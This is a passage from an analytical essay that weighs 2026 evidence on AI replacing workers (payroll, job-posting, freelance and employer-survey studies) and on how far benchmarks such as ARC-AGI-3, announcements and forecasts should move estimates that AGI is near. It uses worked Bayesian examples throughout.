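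The beta may measure something other than agents replacing staff, because a share price doesn't show why investors like a company. The main concern raised in the study is that changes in a company's prospects or staffing plans move both its share price and its job postings. Suppose a retailer freezes hiring, and investors push up its share price because they expect higher profits. If this happens during weeks of rapid growth in agent use, the retailer gets a high beta and then posts few jobs, even if it has never used an agent.

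The test around Claude Code 2.0 reduces this problem, because job postings grew at similar rates at companies with high and low betas before the release and diverged only afterwards. But those betas were estimated from only six months of share prices, when agents never accounted for more than about 15% of tokens in a month. Random noise in the betas would normally hide an effect rather than create one. A greater risk is that some other economic change favoured the same companies' shares in those six months and then reduced their hiring.

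Some independent evidence also supports the measure. Companies with higher betas were later more likely to mention AI agents in their official reports, by 1.39 percentage points on an average of 5.5%. But the estimated effect was largest in the health industry, where much of the work is hands-on care that agents can't do. A large effect there is possible, because hospitals and insurers have large back offices, but one would not expect it to be the largest.

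This study only partly supports the one based on payrolls. Both find the decline among less experienced workers, using completely different data, but in this study the usual exposure scores did little to predict which companies cut their job postings. Both studies compare more exposed groups with less exposed ones, so neither would detect a drop in hiring if AI had caused the same drop everywhere.

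### Studies that find little effect

Comparing firms that use AI with firms that don't is a more direct test, but the results conflict. The economists Humlum and Vestergaard link surveys about AI use in Denmark to official employment records. Lambert and Schindler report that an earlier version of this work found little effect on earnings or hours two years after ChatGPT's release. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, the 2026 version finds the same pattern by age as in the United States, but the changes at a firm are unrelated to whether it encourages its staff to use AI.

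This is a serious problem for the claim that AI caused the decline among young workers, because the decline should be larger where people use AI more. In the United States, though, Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger found that junior employment fell sharply at firms that adopted AI, compared with firms that didn't. They counted a firm as an adopter if it advertised for people to build AI into its operations, which indicates a much bigger commitment than encouraging staff to use a chatbot. Such firms may also differ in other ways, such as already planning to reorganise.

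The Budget Lab at Yale University looks at the whole US workforce. In October 2025 it compared how quickly the mix of occupations had changed in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release with how quickly it changed after computers and the internet arrived, as described in Money's *Don't Blame AI for the Crummy Job Market* (2025). The pace didn't look much different, and the recent shift had begun in 2021, before ChatGPT's release. The Budget Lab's 2026 work, as the Stanford Digital Economy Lab summarises it, finds little relationship between AI exposure and changes in total employment. A follow-up that allows for other differences between occupations reaches the same conclusion.

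These results are good evidence that AI has not yet caused mass unemployment. They are much weaker evidence about replacement on a smaller scale, because the ordinary fluctuations in a national survey would hide a half-percent fall in employment spread over three and a half years.

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab also tracks 12 national indicators of whether AI is transforming the economy. In May 2026, seven indicated no transformation, three gave mild evidence of it and two gave strong evidence. "Transformation" here means explosive growth, in which machines substitute for labour so well that investment alone can keep the economy growing. This is a much more demanding standard than replacing some skilled workers.

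Even the evidence labeled strong is weaker than the label suggests. The first of its two indicators, the share of national income that goes to owners of capital rather than to workers, is rising, but it was rising long before ChatGPT. The second, productivity, should grow faster if machines are doing more of the work, but its growth shows no break from the recent trend.

### Freelance work

Freelance markets should react to AI faster than ordinary employment. A client who no longer needs a translator just stops placing orders.

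Early studies found different effects on content production and other work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study in which the number of writing jobs on one online platform fell by 2% in the four months after ChatGPT's release, while writers' monthly earnings fell by 5.2%. Since earnings fell by more than the number of jobs, writers probably also earned less per job. The report also cites a study in which demand for freelance work such as writing and translation fell sharply, but demand for machine-learning programming rose by 24%.

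Skilled work other than content production may still be at risk. The boom that hurt translators created work for machine-learning programmers because they build AI systems. This is the reinstatement effect from Acemoglu and Restrepo's theory, and it doesn't necessarily extend to freelance bookkeepers or draughtsmen. The writing study also covers a time when chatbots could draft an article but couldn't operate accounting software. Agents now meet the professional standard on about 41% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index. A fair test would need data on freelance orders from 2026, with separate figures for trades that AI companies don't employ.

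Employers' accounts suggest that AI is already replacing workers beyond content production. *The AI and labor landscape 2026* (De Lima, Johnston and Malin, 2026) reports a survey in which firms identified roles that AI had made redundant. Administration was the largest category at 23%, compared with 11% for customer service, 7% for design and creative work and 2% for translation. Translation is a small occupation, so its low share doesn't mean that few translators have lost work.

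### What companies report

More firms are using AI, but the effect on their profits is less clear. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, 2026) reports that the share of US firms that told the Census Bureau they use AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of agents, up from 27% a year earlier. Yet the share of firms reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%.

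If agents were replacing many people at low cost, more companies would probably notice it in their profits. But the figure could be flat for other reasons. Competition may pass the savings on to customers, or firms may spend them on the agents and on people to check the agents' work. Firms already among the 37% could also be saving much more than before without changing the percentage.

De Lima and colleagues report a survey in which firms said whether AI had changed the number of people they employ. For 2025, the share that reported fewer employees because of AI was five percentage points larger than the share that reported more. A year earlier the two shares had been equal. The survey counts each firm once, so a shop that doesn't replace one assistant counts as much as a bank that cuts 5,000 jobs. For 2026, the share of large firms that expected cuts was 13 points larger than the share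 that expected increases, while among small firms the share that expected increases was three points larger. The effect on jobs could therefore be larger than the overall balance suggests.

Firms can easily be wrong about why their workforce shrank, and they have reasons to name AI. A chief executive looks better crediting AI for layoffs than admitting to falling sales or having hired too many people. Klarna's staff had begun to shrink before its chatbot existed. According to De Lima and colleagues, 83% of the 1,200 large companies in a global share index had fewer employees in January 2026 than a year earlier. That is far more than AI could plausibly explain, since only 24% of organisations in the same report named cutting staff as an aim of their AI projects.

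Payroll data also give reason to doubt that AI is causing layoffs on a large scale. Such layoffs should make young people in exposed jobs leave them more often, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that departures had fallen. However, they cite a study of California unemployment claims that found suggestive evidence of more layoffs among graduates in exposed occupations. Announcements can also understate AI's effect. A company that wants its staff to cooperate with an AI agent has good reason not to say it will replace them, and an employer that stops hiring beginners, as Anthropic's managers say they have partly done, has no layoffs to announce.

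## What would be evidence that AGI is near

Employers' slow response to AI so far could mean that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a long way off, or that it is close but firms will take years to reorganise around it. Some people in the industry think it has already arrived. On 3 September 2026 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, ended a press briefing on GPT-6 Astra with the words "Welcome to the AGI era", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Three days later Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, posted "AGI has arrived." Within hours Gary Marcus objected that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions", as Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* recounts.

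Marcus was right to ask for a definition of AGI. Two people can agree about everything Astra does and still disagree about whether it is AGI, because the usual definitions require different evidence.

### What each definition would have us look for

OpenAI's 2018 charter describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A test of this definition would look at jobs, including physical ones such as plumbing and nursing, because the charter makes no exception for physical work. Astra is far from meeting the definition. In November it matched paid freelancers on about a fifth of the projects in the Remote Labor Index, which excludes physical work.

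*Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2023) proposes a scale instead of a single threshold. An AI is "competent" if it does at least as well as the median skilled adult on a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills, and "expert" if it matches the top tenth. The paper rated the ChatGPT of 2023 "emerging", roughly the level of an unskilled person. Placing a newer model on the scale would require knowing how it ranks among many professionals in each field, but GDPval compares it with only one professional per task.

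*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) compares AI with a well-educated adult. It scores ten broad abilities, such as reasoning, vision and long-term memory, taken from a well-tested psychological theory of human intelligence. Each counts for 10% of the score, and 100% means AGI. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero on every part of the test of storing new memories, according to the breakdown in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025).

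An AI with full marks on the other nine abilities would therefore score 90%. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, doubts that anyone should call a system generally intelligent if it retains nothing between sessions. One remedy is a geometric mean, which multiplies the scores together so that high scores can't make up for a zero. GPT-5's four working memory scores have an ordinary average of 43.8 but a geometric mean of 1.9. For the building merchant, the geometric mean is probably more accurate, since a brilliant clerk who forgot everything overnight would never learn which customer pays late every August.

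*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which sorts claims about AGI by the definition they rely on, concludes that the 2025 systems don't meet Hendrycks and colleagues' definition because it requires parity across all the abilities. It also points out that the definition doesn't specify whether good performance on request is enough. An employer would care about that, because a good clerk notices without a prompt that an expected invoice hasn't come.

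François Chollet, an AI researcher who co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation, cares more about how quickly a system learns than about what it can already do. The foundation defines AGI as a system that can learn any skill a person can, with no more experience than the person needs.

An AI that does every office job superbly, but needs months of work by engineers before it can start each new one, might satisfy much of OpenAI's definition of AGI while failing Chollet's. An AI that knew no accounting yet, but learned as fast as a bright school-leaver, would do the opposite. The merchant could use either, though the second might be more useful in the long term.

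### How far an observation should move anyone

An observation is evidence that AGI is near only to the extent that it is likelier if AGI is near than if it isn't. In terms of odds,

odds afterwards = odds beforehand × (chance of the observation if AGI is near / chance of it if AGI is not near)

Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that AGI is near, meaning within five years. That is odds of 1 to 4. An observation that is twice as likely if AGI is near as it is otherwise doubles the odds to 2 to 4, or 33%. To see why, suppose AGI is near in 20 of 100 possible futures. If the observation occurs in 60% of those 20 and in 30% of the other 80, it occurs in 12 + 24 = 36 futures, and AGI is near in 12 of those 36, or 33%.

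Failing to see the observation is also evidence. In the same example, it is missing from 8 of the futures with AGI near and from 56 of the others, so its absence lowers the estimate from 20% to 12.5%. Anyone who would raise their estimate after a success has to lower it at least somewhat after a failure.

A lot of news about AGI is weak evidence by this rule. An executive might well announce AGI if it had arrived, but is almost as likely to announce it without AGI when there is a model to launch or chips to sell. If the announcement is only 1.1 times as likely in the first case, it raises a 20% estimate to about 22%. Multiplying the ratios for a string of results can also overstate the evidence. Five benchmark records with a ratio of two each would raise 20% to 89%, but if the same improvement in training produced all five, the last four add little.

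### When developers aim at the test

Developers can make a test much weaker evidence that AGI is near without cheating. Suppose a high score on a new test is 60% likely if AGI is near and 10% likely if it isn't. Someone who thought there was a 20% chance that AGI is near would raise that to 60% after seeing a high score. Now suppose the test becomes famous and companies train on similar problems, so that a high score is 90% likely if AGI is near and 60% likely if it isn't. The same score would then raise the estimate from 20% to only 27%.

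*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes how this can happen, using the foundation's older tests. In ARC-AGI-1, from 2019, the test-taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids and must work out the rule that turns one grid into the other. A developer can have a model invent puzzles of this kind, solve them, check the solutions with a program and train on the reasoning that worked. After millions of rounds, few puzzles are really new to the model. The foundation believes that something like this happened, whether or not anyone intended it. When the foundation tested Gemini 3, the model's reasoning used the puzzles' colour code, in which 3 is green and 6 is magenta, although the prompt mentioned neither the code nor the test.

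AI has passed several older markers of AGI without widely replacing workers. A computer beat the world chess champion in 1997. In a 2025 experiment by Jones and Bergen, people who chatted with GPT-4.5 and a human at the same time picked the model as the human 73% of the time, enough to pass a common version of the Turing test. OpenAI lists several models at about 98% on ARC-AGI-1, and the hardest tier of FrontierMath challenged models for little more than a year. *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* (2025) quotes Chollet's 2024 caution, made after OpenAI's o3 did well on ARC-AGI-1, that the test was "not an acid test for AGI".

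People once thought some of these feats would require general intelligence. That is equal reason to distrust the next test and the next confident claim about what a machine can't do.

### ARC-AGI-3: from 0.5% to 99.9%

ARC-AGI-3 is a test meant to be harder to prepare for. The player gets a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and a few controls, but no instructions or stated goal. It has to find out by experiment what the controls do and what counts as winning, then use this on harder levels. The private games used for scoring deliberately differ from the public ones. The score for each level is the human's number of actions divided by the AI's, squared, so an AI that takes 100 actions where a fairly good human player takes 10 gets 1%.

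In March 2026 the best model on ARC-AGI-3, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. On 24 July Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% (ARC Prize, *Claude Opus 5*, 2026). In September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the common scaffold, which is the same minimal software for every company's model, and 99.9% on a scaffold that uses OpenAI's own way of managing the model's context (ARC Prize, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*).

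The gap comes mostly from memory. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that the common scaffold discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest moves when the record got too long. The model could still read its own short notes, but it had to work out the game afresh each turn. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old moves instead of deleting them, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. With the same kind of help, Astra scored 96.7% even with its reasoning effort set to none.

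Which of Astra's scores to use depends on the comparison. The fair comparison with Sol's 7.8% is Astra's 62.7%, because both models ran on the common scaffold. Many reports used Astra's 99.9% instead, and The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* corrects the site's own coverage on this point. For a comparison with people, 99.9% seems fairer, since human players remember what they were thinking a moment ago. ARC Prize holds that a future AGI should manage with the common scaffold, and it now publishes both scores.

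The foundation's claim that "Humans can solve 100%" of the games means that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it. OpenAI estimates that the average tester would score 48% on the public games. On 96% of levels, Astra with OpenAI's memory settings used fewer actions than the median person who finished the level. That median excludes people who gave up, so Astra beat a stronger group than typical members of the public. The 99.9% run cost an average of about $342 for each of the 55 games in the set, while testers were paid about $13 per game attempted and $5 for each one they finished.

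For somebody who started at 20%, the jump in scores is stronger evidence because Chollet said beforehand that any rapid improvement would be real progress towards AGI, as Semafor reported. The scores then rose rapidly, from below 1% to 62.7% in about half a year.

But some of the improvement could have happened without AGI being near. OpenAI states that its two memory settings don't specifically target the test, but this leaves open what the model practised in training. According to The Next Web, the older Claude Opus 5 cleared every level using a scaffold that Nvidia built, so the software around a model can make up much of the difference between models. The gain also didn't carry over to all office work. Artificial Analysis rated Astra about 90 Elo points above Sol on long projects with thousands of files, but about 45 points below Sol on its own version of GDPval. A likelihood ratio of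 two, which would raise a 20% probability that AGI is near to 33%, seems defensible, but a ratio of ten would be hard to justify.

OpenAI and ARC Prize disagree less about the results than the headlines suggest. In a statement on OpenAI's launch page, ARC Prize's president, Greg Kamradt, described Astra as "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark". Brockman said he personally believes Astra is AGI but left users to decide, and Android Authority's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) notes that OpenAI isn't officially calling it AGI. Brockman's best argument is that the same model plays unfamiliar games, operates software and helped prove new results about prime numbers. ARC Prize replies that it never intended a perfect score to be proof of AGI. Its games have fixed rules and a definite end, unlike the real world, and its co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call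 this AGI yet". ARC Prize is right, because under the definition in OpenAI's own charter, the evidence would have to come from most kinds of paid work, not a set of puzzle games.

### What each camp expects to see

People who expect rapid progress rely on a feedback loop in which AI helps build better AI. Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that "powerful AI" could come as early as 2026, though it might take much longer. He meant a system smarter than a Nobel laureate in most relevant fields, which could work alone for days or weeks and run as millions of copies. With 2026 almost over, AI looks closer to this standard in mathematics than in working alone for weeks. In May 2025 he also warned that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years, a warning economists can check. Hiring of young workers has fallen far less than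 that so far, but the five years run until 2030.

The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published a more exact scenario, *AI 2027*, in April 2025. In it, an AI company has a "superhuman coder", an AI as good as the best human programmer and cheap enough for the company to run 200,000 copies, by March 2027. Research then speeds up sharply. The superhuman coder is a useful test because it comes early in the scenario and its date is only months away. If it doesn't arrive by then, that would be strong evidence against this schedule but much weaker evidence against AGI in the early 2030s.

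Marcus thinks language models will keep making errors that no competent person would make, however high their scores rise. Artificial Analysis's test of factual knowledge gives his view some support. Of the questions Astra didn't get right, it answered 51% incorrectly instead of declining to answer. But the figure for Sol was 92%, so this weakness is shrinking quickly.

Gary Marcus's markers come from a bet with Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, over whether AI will be able to do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. One task is to write legal briefs without inventing cases, which any careful lawyer can do, and another is to write Pulitzer-quality books. Forrester objects that several of the ten look more like superintelligence than AGI. This seems fair, especially since Marcus helped develop the definition of AGI based on a well-educated adult. Failing only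 the Pulitzer task would be weak evidence against AGI, because very few people can write such a book.

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who long led AI research at Meta, argues that a system trained mainly to predict text won't learn how the physical world behaves. His usual example is a teenager who learns to drive in about 20 hours of practice. A machine that learned a new physical skill with so little experience would be strong evidence against his view, while robots that need hundreds of demonstrations to learn one household chore fit it. His argument is weaker for jobs like bookkeeping, which don't require physical skills such as driving.

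Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, question whether AGI would be a turning point. Their paper *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) compares AI with electricity, which took decades to raise productivity in factories because owners first had to redesign them. They expect safety requirements and slow organisational change to make AI spread at a similar speed. If they are right, mass layoffs are unlikely whether or not capable AI exists, so the absence of layoffs is weak evidence of how near AGI is. If AI replaced workers in many unrelated occupations within a year or two, that would be strong evidence against their view.

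### Forecasts and their fine print

Dates for AGI depend so heavily on wording that a date without its definition is close to useless. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023. The researchers gave even odds that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2047, but when the question was about every occupation, the date was 2116. An occupation consists of tasks, so the two dates ought to be close together, yet they are 69 years apart. The researchers may know a lot about AI, but their dates are not precise measurements. The 2047 date was also 13 years earlier than in a similar survey a year before.

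The community forecast on Metaculus, a forecasting site, has for the past few years mostly put the first "general AI" in the early 2030s. To qualify, a single system has to pass a two-hour Turing test against determined questioners, do well on exams and programming problems, and assemble a complicated model car. Even if the forecast is accurate, it may be of little help to an employer, because a system could meet all of these requirements and still be unable to keep a café supplied with food, or fail to assemble the car and still be able to replace every accountant in the country.

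### Observations that would be harder to fake

Better evidence would be something that today's AI, clever engineering and ordinary economic changes are all unlikely to produce. Learning a job over months may be the best candidate. Suppose the merchant gives an agent the invoices and a new clerk's instructions in January, and nobody changes the model, the scaffold or the instructions afterwards. Suppose also that by June it makes a third as many mistakes, because it has learned which suppliers charge by the pallet and who to call about a missing delivery note.

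An AI system can appear to learn on the job when an engineer adds a rule after each mistake, but the engineer has done the learning. Installing a better model partway through a trial would give the same false impression. Notes are harder to classify. OpenAI's coding agent can now keep notes and search its earlier work when a session outgrows the model's context. Reynolds would call that faking persistence, but if notes alone produced steady improvement for six months, a merchant using the system would have no reason to object. Nobody seems to have published a test that holds everything else fixed for that long. Andon Labs' shops have run for months, but without a human-run shop for comparison.

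It is hard to verify that AI can work unsupervised at stable quality, because errors may go unnoticed. Colleagues may quietly fix them, customers may give up complaining, and an AI checker may be as lenient as the one that overrated freelance projects. Outside experts could measure quality by checking a random sample every month. In a monthly sample of 300 cases, a rise in the error rate from 1% to 4% would mean about 12 errors instead of three, which is unlikely to be chance. Such independent audits would be much stronger evidence than another benchmark record, but no one appears to publish them regularly. Anthropic's own index had no research work at its fully autonomous level in August.

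Success at a kind of work that the AI had not been prepared for would also be strong evidence. The ARC Prize Foundation, which uses puzzles to test this ability, has shown how easily preparation can produce similar results. Researchers tailored scaffolds to a few of its public games. With one of these scaffolds, Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 0% to 97.1% on one game but stayed at 0% on another. An equivalent test for paid work would keep the occupation itself secret until the day of the test, then give the AI the same handbook and week of training as a new employee. Existing tests of professional work keep some tasks private but publish the occupations, so developers know what to prepare for.

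If firms used AI in place of staff and produced the same output, that would be direct evidence of replacement. But a firm can appear to do this when it is correcting earlier overhiring, sending work abroad or letting service get worse. Economists can see a firm's headcount and revenue, but hardly anyone records whether the work stayed as good. Replacement would be weaker evidence of AGI, because AT&T replaced its telephone operators with mechanical switches. Stronger evidence of AGI would be one general model replacing people in many unrelated jobs, with little redesign for each.

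Falling wages for skilled remote work would suggest that employers have a cheaper alternative, but that alternative might be skilled people in poorer countries. A recession can also push pay down. Average pay can even rise when AI replaces some workers and the rest take a pay cut. A firm with ten senior analysts on £60,000 and ten juniors on £30,000 pays an average of £45,000. If AI replaces all the juniors and the firm cuts the seniors' pay by a tenth, the average rises to £54,000. Economists can avoid being misled by using payroll records and job advertisements to follow pay for the same kind of job at the same level of experience. So far, the study of companies' exposure to agents found fewer job postings at the most exposed companies but no fall in the wages they advertised.
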